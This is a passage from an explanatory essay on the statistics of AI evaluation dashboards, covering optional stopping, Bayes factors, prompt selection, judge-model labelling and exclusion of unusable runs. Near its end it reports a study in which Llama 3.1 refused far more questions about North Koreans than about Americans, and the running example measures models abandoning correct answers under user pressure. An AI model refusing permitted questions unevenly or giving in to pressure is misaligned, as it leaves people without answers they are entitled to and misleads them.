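Suppose a dashboard compares 1,000 pairs of models, of which 500 are equal and 500 differ by amounts that follow the prior. The maintainer announces a gap whenever the Bayes factor reaches 10. If this happens for 10 of the equal pairs, it will happen for about 100 of the others. About 9% of the announcements are then false, which matches the posterior probability that the models are equal. The false positive rate, by contrast, is 10 of the 500 equal pairs, or 2%.

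If all 1,000 pairs are equal, the same procedure produces 20 announcements, each with a stated probability of 91%, and all of them are false. The error comes from the prior, which assumed that half the pairs would differ, and not from Bayes's theorem. Patra and Jha call a guarantee that depends on the prior in this way "coherence given the prior" and list it separately from control of false alarms.

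Both sides are therefore right about their own average. The Bayesian averages over all the true values allowed by the prior, while the critic asks what happens at one value, usually zero. The critic's question is hard to avoid on a public dashboard because readers have not agreed to the maintainer's prior and nobody knows what share of the pairs are equal. Exact equality is a realistic possibility when someone compares this week's version of a model with last week's.

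A prior can allow for this by giving equality its own probability. The table shows the results for the running example if equality gets 50% and the other 50% is spread over possible gaps in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each row describes a gap that just reaches p = 0.05.

| Day | Observed gap (points) | Bayes factor in favour of a real gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1 | 2.1 |
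| 10 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

A result that barely passes the ordinary significance test is weak evidence of a difference on day 1, and by day 30 it slightly favours equality. This prior is much harder to exploit through optional stopping than a flat one. If the hypothesis of no effect has no unknown parameters, the Bayes factor is also an e-value, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 when that hypothesis is true is at most 5%.

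David Cox objected in the 1959 debate that such a prior partly prejudges the matter. It spreads probability over large gaps and leaves very little for tiny ones, so a real gap of 2 points can look like no gap. Savage agreed that these priors often fail to describe anyone's real opinion, but he saw that as a reason to find a better prior.

George Barnard, who first proposed the principle in 1947, had by then narrowed it. Barnard now thought the stopping rule was irrelevant when an analyst compares fully specified alternatives, but relevant when the question is whether the data fit one hypothesis. The change surprised Savage, who had first heard the principle from Barnard in 1952 and thought it scandalous that a statistician could propose something "so patently wrong".

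### When Bayes factors tolerate optional stopping

In 2014, the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder revived the Bayesian claim that stopping rules don't matter, using a simulation. It generated 20,000 data sets with no effect and 20,000 with an effect, and stopped adding observations to each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. The stated odds matched the actual ones. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2020) compares this to a weather forecaster whose "30% chance of rain" days turn out wet 30% of the time.

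Rouder drew a new true effect from the prior for every data set with an effect. In an earlier version of their paper, *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (2017), de Heide and Grünwald instead fixed the true effect at 0.3 standard deviations and applied a popular Bayesian version of the t-test. The stated odds were slightly off with ten observations per data set, but with optional stopping they were clearly too high on average in the data sets that stopped early. Other plausible effect sizes gave similar results.

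The published paper sorts priors into three types:

- **Type 0** priors apply to certain quantities that both hypotheses share, such as an unknown spread. The odds stay calibrated whatever the true value of that quantity.
- **Type I** priors are defaults that do not depend on the design of the study, such as the one on the size of the effect in the t-test. The odds stay calibrated on average over the prior, but not for each true effect.
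- **Type II** priors depend on the design or the stopping rule. The stopping rule principle fails for them, because a different plan means a different prior.

Jeffreys' prior, a common default for rates, belongs to the last type. It also assigns about ten times as much probability to a rate within one percentage point of 0% or 100% as to one between 49% and 51%, which is an odd belief. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use this prior whether they would accept a bet that it makes favourable, and most refused. Analysts who would not bet on a prior have little reason to trust a guarantee that holds on average over it.

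When a dashboard tests whether model A's rate is exactly 20%, the 5% limit holds because the hypothesis of no effect leaves nothing unknown. If it instead tests whether A and B have the same rate, the shared rate is unknown, and no Type 0 prior exists for it. De Heide and Grünwald found that the odds from a standard default Bayes factor for this second test were not calibrated at each value of the shared rate. They acknowledge that the Bayesian t-test did well in a 2017 simulation study by Schönbrodt and colleagues, but warn against assuming that the same holds for comparisons of rates.

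### How optstop decides when to stop

AISI's tool, optstop, avoids some of these difficulties because it estimates a model's score on a task instead of testing a hypothesis. It stops when the estimate is precise enough. Toby Pilditch of AISI describes the tool in *Knowing When to Stop*, published in August 2026, and cites the stopping rule principle as a key justification.

Optstop's main rule stops a test when the credible interval, 97% by default, is narrower than a set width. A width of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 means a precision of about ±2.5 percentage points. Optstop applies the rule to repeated attempts at a single question and to the model's average over all the questions in a task. For the average, it uses a hierarchical model, which assumes that each question has its own success rate, drawn from a common distribution. The estimate for a question with few attempts therefore also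 uses data from the other questions.

Optstop has a fallback rule for when the interval narrows too slowly. It fits a straight line to the most recent widths and stops if the line is nearly flat and the decline is not speeding up again. The final interval may then be wider than the target.

Optstop is more cautious when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a safety test may be meant to find a single rare success. It multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval must be narrower than 0.01 instead of 0.05. It also makes the fallback rule five times as strict.

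The principle strictly requires a fixed prior, as Pilditch acknowledges, so it does not cover every part of optstop. For single questions, optstop adjusts the prior to the answers already collected. Its model for the average over questions uses a fixed prior.

### What the nine tests measured

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of scoring with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions with ten attempts per question, or about 2,000 trials. Every test ran in shadow mode, meaning it ran to the end while optstop recorded where it would have stopped.

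| Kind of score | Trials saved | Average deviation from the full run (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 59–84% | 0.006 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 57–92% | 0.001 |
| Continuous | 93–97% | 0.011 |

The average deviation over all nine was 0.006, and the largest was 0.022. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a summary for evaluators, describes this as saving trials without affecting the estimates.

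That is a fair description if the full run is the standard, but the full run is itself an estimate. It also includes the stopped run, which pulls the two results together. Both runs share any error from the choice of questions, so comparing them cannot detect it. In the middling right-or-wrong test, GPT-4o answered the same 198 science questions in both runs. If its chances of answering correctly were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the choice of questions alone would give a standard error of about 2 points when estimating its ability on such questions in general.

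In a second check, Pilditch replayed the data in 15 random orders. For right-or-wrong and continuous scores, the interval at the stopping point contained the full-run estimate in all 90 replays. Pilditch notes that this confirms the precision target but does not show that the intervals contain the true value as often as they should.

Pilditch comes closer to measuring an error rate in an appendix, which uses simulated evaluations with known true rates to choose between two statistical models. Each simulated evaluation had 20, 50 or 100 questions, with ten attempts at each. Nominal 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. The sample sizes were fixed, so early stopping did not cause the shortfall.

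The likely cause is again the choice of questions. Optstop's interval describes the model's average on the questions it was asked, but the simulation compared it with the average over all questions of that kind. The choice of questions and the randomness of repeated answers contribute equally to the error in this simulation. An interval that allows for only one of them is too narrow by a factor of √2, which reduces its coverage from 94% to 82%. An evaluator who cares only about those questions can therefore trust the interval more than one who wants to generalise from them. Pilditch reports no simulation that combines known true rates with the default stopping rules and counts how often the final interval misses the true rate.

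The nine tests also did not exercise two of optstop's three rules. The lowest score, about 5%, was too high to trigger the extra-caution rule, and no test triggered the fallback rule. Pilditch tested the fallback rule separately, but with a threshold 100 times looser than the default, so its behaviour under default settings is unknown.

### Why stopping on precision is safer, and where it fails

Stopping on significance selects results that are far from zero, but stopping on precision mostly does not, because the width of an interval depends mainly on the amount of data. If the maintainer in the running example stops when the 95% interval for the gap between the models is ±2 points, that takes about 3,070 conversations per model, or 31 days. If either model's observed rate is one point higher, the maintainer needs about 60 more conversations, less than a day's worth. The stopping point therefore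 hardly depends on which model is ahead or by how much, and a test at that point has a false positive rate of about 5%. The maintainer must choose the width in advance, since tightening it after a disappointing result would be optional stopping again.

For a single rate, the width does depend on the estimate. By the usual formula, a 97% interval of ±2.5 points needs about 1,880 conversations at an observed rate of 50%, 1,210 at 20% and 360 at 5%. When the true rate is below 50%, a chance run of low results narrows the interval and ends the test sooner, while a high run prolongs the test, so later data can correct it. The average reported rate is therefore slightly too low. At a true rate of 20%, the bias is about 0.05 points, which is negligible.

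The effect of optional stopping can be serious when the rate is near zero. With a flat prior on the rate, a model that keeps its answer in the first 68 conversations has a 97% interval from 0% to just under 5%, which meets the target. If the model really abandons 2% of its answers, this happens in a quarter of tests, and the maintainer reports that it never abandoned one. The reverse happens near 100%, where optstop has no extra safeguard.

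Pilditch's test of the safeguard shows that the error can also go the other way. In simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%, optstop without the safeguard stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate. This is probably because its prior is centred on 50% and still influences the estimate after so few trials. With the safeguard on, optstop continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

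However, Pilditch ran this test with the safeguard set to apply below 10%, whereas the default is 1%. If optstop compares the 2.7% estimate with the default threshold, the safeguard would stay off in the case it was meant to catch. A minimum sample size fixed in advance does not depend on the estimate. A model that abandons its answers at a true rate of 2% would complete 300 conversations without abandoning any only about once in 430 tests.

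## Choosing among prompt versions

Sequential tests and Bayesian stopping rules do not correct for a choice among prompt versions. A maintainer who tries ten wordings and keeps the one with the most striking result will overstate that result. Part of the excess comes from chance and shrinks as the sample grows, but the rest comes from real differences between wordings and does not.

### How prompt versions enter a dashboard

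In the running example, someone has to write the instructions that set up each conversation, and usually revises them. Vaccaro points out that researchers who study people usually fix their materials before collecting data, whereas those who study AI models often refine their prompts in response to the models' output. This makes it hard to separate testing the prompt from testing the model.

Most revisions have a good reason, such as softening the wording after a few conversations in which the simulated user sounds rude. But looking for such reasons only after an unwelcome result can bias the scores on the page. Suppose the maintainer expects model A to rarely abandon its answers, and rewrites the prompt until the model abandons 20 or fewer out of 100. A filter on the page shows only the latest version. If the true rate is 20% under every wording, the page will show about 17% on average.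 A filter for "valid" versions creates the same bias if the maintainer decides which versions are valid after seeing their scores.

A new prompt version also disrupts the trend line. If the line continues across the change, a rewording can look like a change in the model. If the maintainer removes the old results, readers cannot see that an earlier wording gave a different result. The maintainer can avoid both problems by marking the date of the change, keeping the old results on the page and running the two versions side by side for a while. Three days of overlap would measure the shift in model A's rate with a standard error of 3.3 points, so detecting a small shift would take a longer overlap.

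### The expected maximum of several prompts

Suppose the maintainer tries ten prompt versions on model A, with 100 conversations each, and reports the one with the highest abandonment rate. Each observed rate has a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the maintainer will typically report about 26%, which is 6 points above the true rate. This is an example of the winner's curse, in which an option chosen for its high score tends to have a true value below that score.

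| Prompts tried | Expected maximum (standard deviations) | Excess with 100 conversations each (points) | With 400 each | With 3,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 1.8 |

The first few attempts inflate the best score the most. Going from one prompt to five adds 4.7 points, while going from 20 to 100 adds only 2.5. This excess shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many conversations.

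Choosing the prompt version with the largest gap between models A and B exaggerates the result more than choosing the one with the highest rate for a single model, because a gap is noisier than a single rate. If the models are equal, the largest gap in A's favor across ten versions averages 8.7 points.

These figures assume independent conversations. If all ten prompts use the same questions, the difficulty of those questions raises or lowers all ten rates together, without affecting which prompt scores best. With a correlation of 0.5 between the rates, the excess for ten prompts falls from 6.2 points to 4.4.

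### Why more data does not cure selection

Suppose now that the wording does affect the models, and that model A's true rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points around an average of 20%. The observed rates then vary because of both the wording and noise. If τ is the standard deviation of the true rates and σ is that of the noise, the winning prompt's expected lead over the average is the expected maximum from the table multiplied by √(τ² + σ²). The share of this lead that is real is τ² / (τ² + σ²).

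| Conversations per prompt | Winner's reported lead, best of 10 (points) | Real part | Noise part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 500 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| No limit | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |

As the sample grows, the noise part disappears but the real part increases, because the maintainer gets better at finding the wording with the highest true rate. With 3,000 conversations per prompt, the reported rate of nearly 25% is accurate for that wording, but it is misleading about model A overall, which abandons 20% of its answers under a typical wording.

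The effect on comparisons is worse. Suppose models A and B score equally on average over all wordings, but the gap between them varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 100 conversations per model and prompt, a maintainer who tries ten prompts has a 35% chance of finding at least one under which model A is significantly worse. With 3,000 conversations, the chance is 95%, and it is the same for finding a prompt under which model B is significantly worse. Repeating the test with the same wording would probably confirm either result, so it would not expose the problem.

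### How much wording changes results

The 3 points are an assumption. Measured effects range from practically nothing to enough to turn a ranking upside down.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, asked GPT-4o difficult science questions 100 times each under several wordings. Replacing "Please answer" with "I order you to answer" changed its accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points, in either direction. They highlighted the most extreme questions, which exaggerates the differences somewhat, but chance cannot explain a 60-point difference when the standard error is at most 7 points. But the differences balanced out over the whole set of questions. A tracker with only seven prompts, such as LLM Weather, is therefore more sensitive to wording than a benchmark with hundreds of questions.

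*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the US law school admission test and found that prompt wording made no measurable difference. Frontier models scored 97–99% whether they received no extra prompt, an expert persona or a strict answer format. The study used 1,037 questions, enough to show that any differences were negligible, although models so close to a perfect score have little room to vary. One small model seemed sensitive to the prompt on a first set of 77 questions (p = 0.010), but the effect disappeared on the larger set (p = 0.617), which suggests that it was noise.

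*One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared six small embedding models, which turn text into numbers for tasks such as search. It tested about 40 prompts on each of 11 tasks and found that the benchmark's default prompt overstated some models' performance and understated others'. Changing the prompt could move a model from last place to first. The models had at most 0.6 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the large chatbots on most dashboards.

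A maintainer therefore cannot assume that wording matters, or that it doesn't, without trying several versions on the models and tasks in question.

### Thousands of specifications for one question

Vaccaro shows how far conclusions can vary when a researcher changes several things at once. Vaccaro tested anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. The study combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 specifications. An index measured how strongly the anchor pulled the model's estimates in each specification. Zero means no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

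The results ran from negative values, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to values above 1. Depending on which specifications they report, researchers could conclude that language models share the human bias, that they don't, or that they have the opposite one. Reporting several models does not necessarily help, and can create what Vaccaro calls an illusion of robustness. A researcher who reports that three models all show human-like anchoring may have picked those three because they fit the claim, since nine models give 84 possible sets of three.

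The range overstates the effect of arbitrary choices, though. The anchoring effect may really differ between models and between questions, so only the prompts, the presentation and the outlier rule are choices of method. Noise also widens the range. Even if all the true values were the same, the highest and lowest of 2,430 independent estimates would be about 3.5 standard errors from the average. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models are subject to anchoring.

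A finding can also pass such a test. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, a 2026 conference paper, Crainic, Yee and Koh studied language models simulating American survey respondents. They defined a multiverse of 2,592 specifications, each a combination of model, persona, question framing, system prompt, temperature and number of examples, and tested 600 of them on three questions from a 2024 election survey. The simulated Democrats and Republicans differed in the expected direction in 95% of specifications on two questions and 83% on the third, compared with a threshold of about 49% derived from shuffled data.

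Which choice mattered most depended on the topic. On gun control, the framing of the question accounted for 16% of the variance in the answers, 2.5 times as much as the choice of model, but on the other two questions the model mattered most. Crainic and colleagues also found that, on the well-posed questions, almost every specification got the direction of the gap between the parties right. But the simulated gaps were 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as those among real respondents. Agreement between prompts therefore protects against picking a lucky wording but not against an error that all the wordings share.

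### When a model labels the data

The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect a dashboard's results. The judge is a language model that reads each conversation and labels it. In the running example, it would decide whether model A abandoned its answer, and its instructions would have to cover unclear cases such as partial retractions. Changing these instructions can change the result even when models A and B's responses stay the same.

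Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices lead to a wrong conclusion. The title refers to statistical "p-hacking". They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science that already had human labels. One task was to decide whether sentences in British party manifestos were economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels, using five to seven prompts per task. The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones, and checked whether the models' labels led to the same conclusion as the human ones.

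For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant effect in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. At least one combination hid a real effect in 98.1% of cases and reversed its direction in 68.3%. With only the seven best models, a false effect was still possible for 69.7% of hypotheses.

These percentages depend heavily on the number of attempts. Seven models with five prompts each make 35 combinations, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would occur for 83% of hypotheses. The error rate of a single combination is more worrying, because it also affects a researcher who tries only one prompt and has no preferred outcome. GPT-4o, one of the best models in the study, produced a false effect in 26% of cases on average, about five times the nominal rate.

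*Language Model Hacking*, a blog post by Dallas Card, accepts Baumann and colleagues' main conclusion but questions how they counted errors. They treated the human labels as the truth, although a strong model may sometimes be more reliable than a crowd worker. Many of their hypotheses came from splitting texts by length or by whether they contained a certain word, and such groups probably differ slightly. Some of the "false" effects may therefore be real differences that the human labels failed to detect. Card would have preferred the team to use more random splits, where any systematic difference is certain to be false.

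Prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors, which seems to contradict the study's title. But this figure compares only broad types of prompt, such as detailed and brief ones, and the whole statistical model explained only 15% of the variation. Writing a longer prompt or adding examples therefore does little to prevent wrong conclusions, but two prompts of the same type can still lead to opposite conclusions about a particular hypothesis.

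It is also hard to find the best instructions for a judge. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared five wordings by how well the judge's scores matched human ones. When the researchers resampled the data, the default wording came first in only 5% to 24% of samples. Five equally good wordings would each come first in 20%, so the winner of such a comparison is determined mostly by noise.

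Human labels offer better protection against false positives. Baumann and colleagues got false positives in about 10% of cases when they used 100 human labels and no model labels, compared with 30–40% when they combined human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections brought the rate down to its nominal level, but could increase the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. A dashboard's maintainer cannot have people read every conversation, but can label a random hundred by hand and compare the judge's errors on model A with its errors on model B. Errors distort the comparison less when the judge makes the same ones on both models than when it misreads only one model's style.

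### Reading a specification curve

The most direct remedy is to run every reasonable prompt and publish all the results. A specification curve shows them in two panels. The upper panel plots the estimate from each specification, sorted from lowest to highest, with its confidence interval. The lower panel is a grid with one column for each estimate, marked to show the choices that produced it.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) plots 4,392 estimates that AI agents produced while analysing an international survey on immigration and support for welfare. A grid below the estimates shows seven kinds of choice, including the statistical method and the set of countries. If one choice decided the outcome, its marks would cluster at one end of the grid. No single choice separated the positive results from the negative ones, so the direction of the conclusion depended on combinations of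 choices.

A reader should first compare the slope of the curve with the width of the intervals, because noise alone also produces a slope. In the running example, ten prompts with 100 conversations per model would give sorted gaps averaging about ±8.7, ±5.7, ±3.7, ±2.1 and ±0.7 points, although the true gap is zero for every prompt. Only a spread greater than the standard error suggests that wording matters. If the ten gaps have a standard deviation of 6.4 points and the standard error is 5.7, the estimated real variation is √(6.4² − 5.7²), or about 3 points. However, ten prompts give only a rough estimate of the spread, and chance alone could easily produce a standard deviation of 6.4.

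The share of specifications on one side of zero is also easy to misread. Rohrer and colleagues warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers treat the most common result as the most likely to be correct. If model A looks worse under 8 of 10 prompts, that does not mean there is an 80% probability that A is worse, since the prompts may not be equally good and may share the same questions. Adding ten paraphrases of one unfavourable prompt could raise the count to 18 of 20 with hardly any new information.

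An analyst can test the curve as a whole by shuffling the data. If both models receive the same questions, the analyst randomly swaps the labels A and B within each pair of answers, recalculates all ten gaps, and repeats this a few thousand times. If a question appears under several prompts, its labels must be swapped under all of them or none. The p-value is the share of shuffled curves whose median gap is at least as large as the real one. This method accounts for the number of specifications and any overlap between them. A significant result does not show which specifications to believe. Rohrer and colleagues also note that critics have questioned whether readers are interested in the hypothesis behind such a test, that there is no effect anywhere in the multiverse.

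### Averaging and fresh samples

Many readers want a single number, and the average over all the prompts is a better choice than the highest result and makes better use of the same budget. The table uses the example in which model A's true rate varies by 3 points between prompts, and shows how far the reported rate typically is from the average over all such wordings.

| How the dashboard uses 3,000 conversations | Error from chance (points) | Error from the choice of wordings | Total standard error |
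|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 3,000 conversations | 0.7 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 10 prompts, 300 each | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 30 prompts, 100 each | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Even with ten times as many conversations, the single prompt would have an error of 3.0 points. As with topics, the mix of prompts should stay the same from day to day. Averaging is less useful when one wording matters more than the others. For example, a company that has already chosen a system prompt for its product needs the result for that prompt.

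A maintainer who wants to report a chosen prompt can use a fresh sample to remove the part of its lead that came from noise. After picking the best of ten prompts, the maintainer runs another 100 conversations with that prompt and reports only the new result. In the original running example, this requires 10% more conversations and lowers the expected figure from 26% to 20%. Pooling the old and new conversations would leave half of the excess. Trying the second-best prompt when the fresh result disappoints would start the selection again.

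A fresh sample does not remove the part of the lead that comes from the prompt's wording. If some wordings make model A give in more often, the new conversations will correctly show a high rate for the chosen prompt, so the report has to say that the maintainer chose it from ten.

### Correcting for the winner's curse

A fresh sample is not always available, because many benchmarks have a fixed set of questions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction for this case. Their setting is adaptive benchmarking, in which software searches for a better prompt by testing candidates on benchmark questions. The correction, which they call SIREN, works as follows:

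1. Finish the search, then freeze the shortlist of candidate prompts. In the main experiments, it had six or ten.
2. Take evaluation questions that the search did not use and split them at random into two halves.
3. Score every candidate on the first half, and turn the scores into weights. Better candidates get more weight.
4. Calculate the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the second half.
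5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new splits, ten in all, and average the results.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions 2,000 times. The calculation allows for each question's effect on the choice of weights as well as its effect on the final score.

Each split uses different questions to choose the weights and to score the result, so a candidate's luck on the first half doesn't inflate the score. Zhang and colleagues use gradual weights because picking a single winner causes problems when two candidates are close. In a simulation, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time with a single winner, compared with at least 93.7% with gradual weights.

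The tests of SIREN covered 176 cases, combining two subjects (mathematics and law), 11 open models, two search methods and four search budgets. On average, the best candidate's score on all the evaluation questions was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN stayed within 0.2 points of the reference value.

This comparison makes the winner's curse look larger than it was. Under the default setting, each candidate's weight is proportional to e^s, where s is its score between 0 and 1. For ten prompts with scores from 14% to 26%, the weights would range only from about 9.4% to 10.6%. The reference value is therefore close to a plain average of the shortlist, so the best candidate's lead over it partly reflects real differences between the prompts. When Zhang and colleagues used fresh data to compare each method with the quantity it was meant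 to estimate, the average error was 0.22 points for reporting the best candidate and 0.24 for SIREN. Each method was right in 165 of 176 cases about whether the search had improved on the default prompt.

With more than 1,100 evaluation questions and at most ten candidates, there was apparently little noise left to correct. The correction makes a bigger difference when samples are small, as with the 100 conversations per prompt in the running example. It also assumes a fixed shortlist, so its error guarantee does not cover the search that produced the candidates.

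Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, take a different approach and subtract an estimate of the winner's excess. They developed the method for leaderboards of models, but it would work in the same way for a list of prompts tested on the same tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, the calculation has four steps:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank the models on this sample.
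2. Take the winner's score on the sample and subtract the same model's score on all 500 tasks.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences. Winners tend to have had a lucky sample, so the average is positive.
4. Multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73, because the full set of tasks is less noisy than the samples.

The two models tied for first place among 173 had each solved 79.2% of the tasks, and the correction lowered this to 78.3%. This 0.9-point reduction is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's record score in 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest for a benchmark with only 50 tasks and 81 models.

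Xu and colleagues checked the method by choosing a winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. On average, the winner scored 2.38 points higher on the first half than on the second, and the correction reduced this excess to 0.73. In a simulation with known true scores, the excess fell from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical total error fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction removes the winner's average advantage but doesn't account for how lucky a particular winner was.

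The calculation also needs the results of every candidate. If a maintainer has deleted nine of ten prompt versions, or a company has tested private model variants that it never submitted, resampling the published scores cannot show how many candidates the winner beat, and the correction will be too small.

### Who decides which prompts are reasonable

All these remedies depend on a list of prompts that someone has to write. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) objects that comparing prompts can only identify the best one in a small set that reflects the researchers' intuitions. There are endless ways to phrase an instruction and no agreed population to sample from. Card likewise doubts that anyone can describe all the reasonable configurations, and adds that running so many experiments may cost too much.

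Experience with human data supports the objection. Rohrer and colleagues recount a dispute over how teenagers' use of digital technology relates to their well-being. Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve analysis on three data sets and concluded that any association was small. Twenge and colleagues disagreed with some of their choices, ran their own specification curve on the same data, and found a substantial negative association between well-being and social media use among girls. Running thousands of specifications did not settle the question because the teams disagreed about which ones belonged in the analysis.

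They also measured partly different things, which is a common problem with large multiverses. Rohrer and colleagues describe another case, in which a critic defined one precise question and found that many of the original specifications, which had produced much of the variation, did not address it. In the running example, a user who politely expresses doubt and a user who claims to be a professor put different kinds of pressure on the model. If model A gives in to one and not the other, that difference is a finding about the model. The dashboard should report the two results separately and average only wordings meant to measure the same thing.

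Vaccaro accepts that any single specification is arbitrary and that no study can cover all of them, and proposes committing in advance to a set of models and prompts and a rule for combining the results. The list may still be poor, but nobody can adjust it to suit the outcome. Publishing the full list also lets a reader who rejects some of the prompts recalculate the average without them. A dashboard that uses a single prompt also makes an arbitrary choice, but its readers cannot see how much the results depend on it.

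Without such a commitment, the maintainer can still influence the result by choosing which prompts to include, though by less than with a single prompt. In the example with real differences of 3 points, the best of ten prompts is 4.6 points above the average, however large the sample. Averaging over the five most favourable of the ten can still move the result by 2.2 points.

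## Excluding runs and changing the analysis after seeing results

A maintainer who has fixed the stopping day and the prompts still has to decide which results count. It is often right to exclude conversations that end in a refusal, an unreadable answer or a crash, and tasks that turn out to be faulty. But exclusions can make two equally good models score differently if different kinds or numbers of conversations are dropped for each, or if the maintainer decides what to drop after seeing the scores.

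### What gets dropped or altered

| What happened | When a correction is right | How it can bias a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The score covers only completed answers, and the page shows refusals separately | A model may refuse the very conversations in which it would have done badly |
| Unreadable answer | The harness misread a clear answer, and the maintainer re-scores every model's saved answers | A model that ignores the required format escapes any penalty |
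| Timeout | The delay came from the network or the provider | Long answers time out more often, and they may differ from short ones |
| Outage or usage limit | The model never received the task | The maintainer may look for outages only after a low score |
| Task judged broken | The fault exists whichever model attempts the task | An audit of one model's failures raises that model's score |
| New harness | The maintainer reruns every model | Retired models keep their old scores |

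Whether a run can be excluded depends mainly on whether the model's own behaviour could have caused the missing data. Dropping conversations lost to a power cut only makes the result less precise, because the power cut is unrelated to what the model would have answered. Dropping refusals, however, removes part of the behaviour under study.

Benchmarks have different rules for refusals and unreadable answers. *GYROval* (2026), which measures the cultural values that language models express, excludes them. *JMed48k* (2026), a set of questions from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts them as wrong, because a model that gives no answer has not given a correct one. This makes sense for an exam, but in a test that removes the images from the questions, some GPT-5 models got no credit for replying that the figure was missing, which is arguably the best possible reply. *JMed48k* examines these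 cases separately by forcing the model to guess.

### Nineteen unusable conversations

On the Tuesday in the running example, model A abandoned 26 of 100 correct answers and model B abandoned 14. Suppose that 4 of A's conversations and 15 of B's were in fact unusable, and that the dashboard had counted them as holding firm. Other rules give other results:

| Treatment of unusable conversations | Model A | Model B | Gap (points) | p-value |
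|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as holding firm | 26 of 100 (26%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 12 | 0.03 |
| Excluded | 26 of 96 (27.1%) | 14 of 85 (16.5%) | 10.6 | 0.09 |
| Retried | 27 of 100 (27%) | 17 of 100 (17%) | 10 | 0.09 |
| Counted as giving in | 30 of 100 (30%) | 29 of 100 (29%) | 1 | 0.88 |

The row for retries assumes that the new conversations end in an abandoned answer at the true rate of 20%, which is about 1 of A's 4 and 3 of B's 15. A maintainer who chooses the rule after seeing this table can report either a significant gap or a practical tie.

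Worst-case bounds show how much the gap depends on the choice. Model A's count must lie between 26 and 30, and model B's between 14 and 29. The gap could therefore be anywhere from −3 points, if all of B's unusable conversations and none of A's would have ended in an abandoned answer, to +16 points in the opposite case. This 19-point range is the sum of the two models' shares of unusable conversations, so more data does not narrow it if those shares stay the same.

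The bounds are wide because they assume nothing about the missing conversations. A maintainer can also check how small a change would alter the conclusion. If one of B's 15 unusable conversations would have ended in an abandoned answer, and none of A's would have, the gap would fall to 11 points and no longer be statistically significant. The page should also show that A had 4 unusable conversations and B had 15, because that difference is stronger evidence (p of about 0.01) than the gap the dashboard reported.

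Exclusion can also make two equal models look different if, as in the earlier betting example, the lost conversations are all long arguments in which the model held firm until time ran out. Suppose both models abandon 20 of 100 answers, but A loses 4 conversations this way and B loses 15. After exclusion, A's rate is 20 of 96 (20.8%) and B's is 20 of 85 (23.5%). This false gap of 2.7 points would be significant in about two out of three 30-day tests.

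Clinical trials have a similar problem when patients stop taking a drug. Those who stop because it makes them ill are not a random sample, so leaving them out would make the drug look better than it is. The standard analysis, called intention-to-treat, therefore compares all enrolled patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to. A dashboard can likewise count every conversation it started and give both models the same questions. But doctors can often still find out what happened to a patient who stopped treatment, while a conversation that broke off has no later outcome to look up. The maintainer therefore has to treat "no usable answer" as its own outcome or report bounds on the result.

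### When refusals carry the result

In a study of nationality bias, dropping refusals from the data removed much of the unequal treatment the researchers were looking for. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small open models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. Two never refused. The third, Llama 3.1, refused 43 of 60 questions about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In a second set of questions, about practical decisions such as housing assistance, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans.

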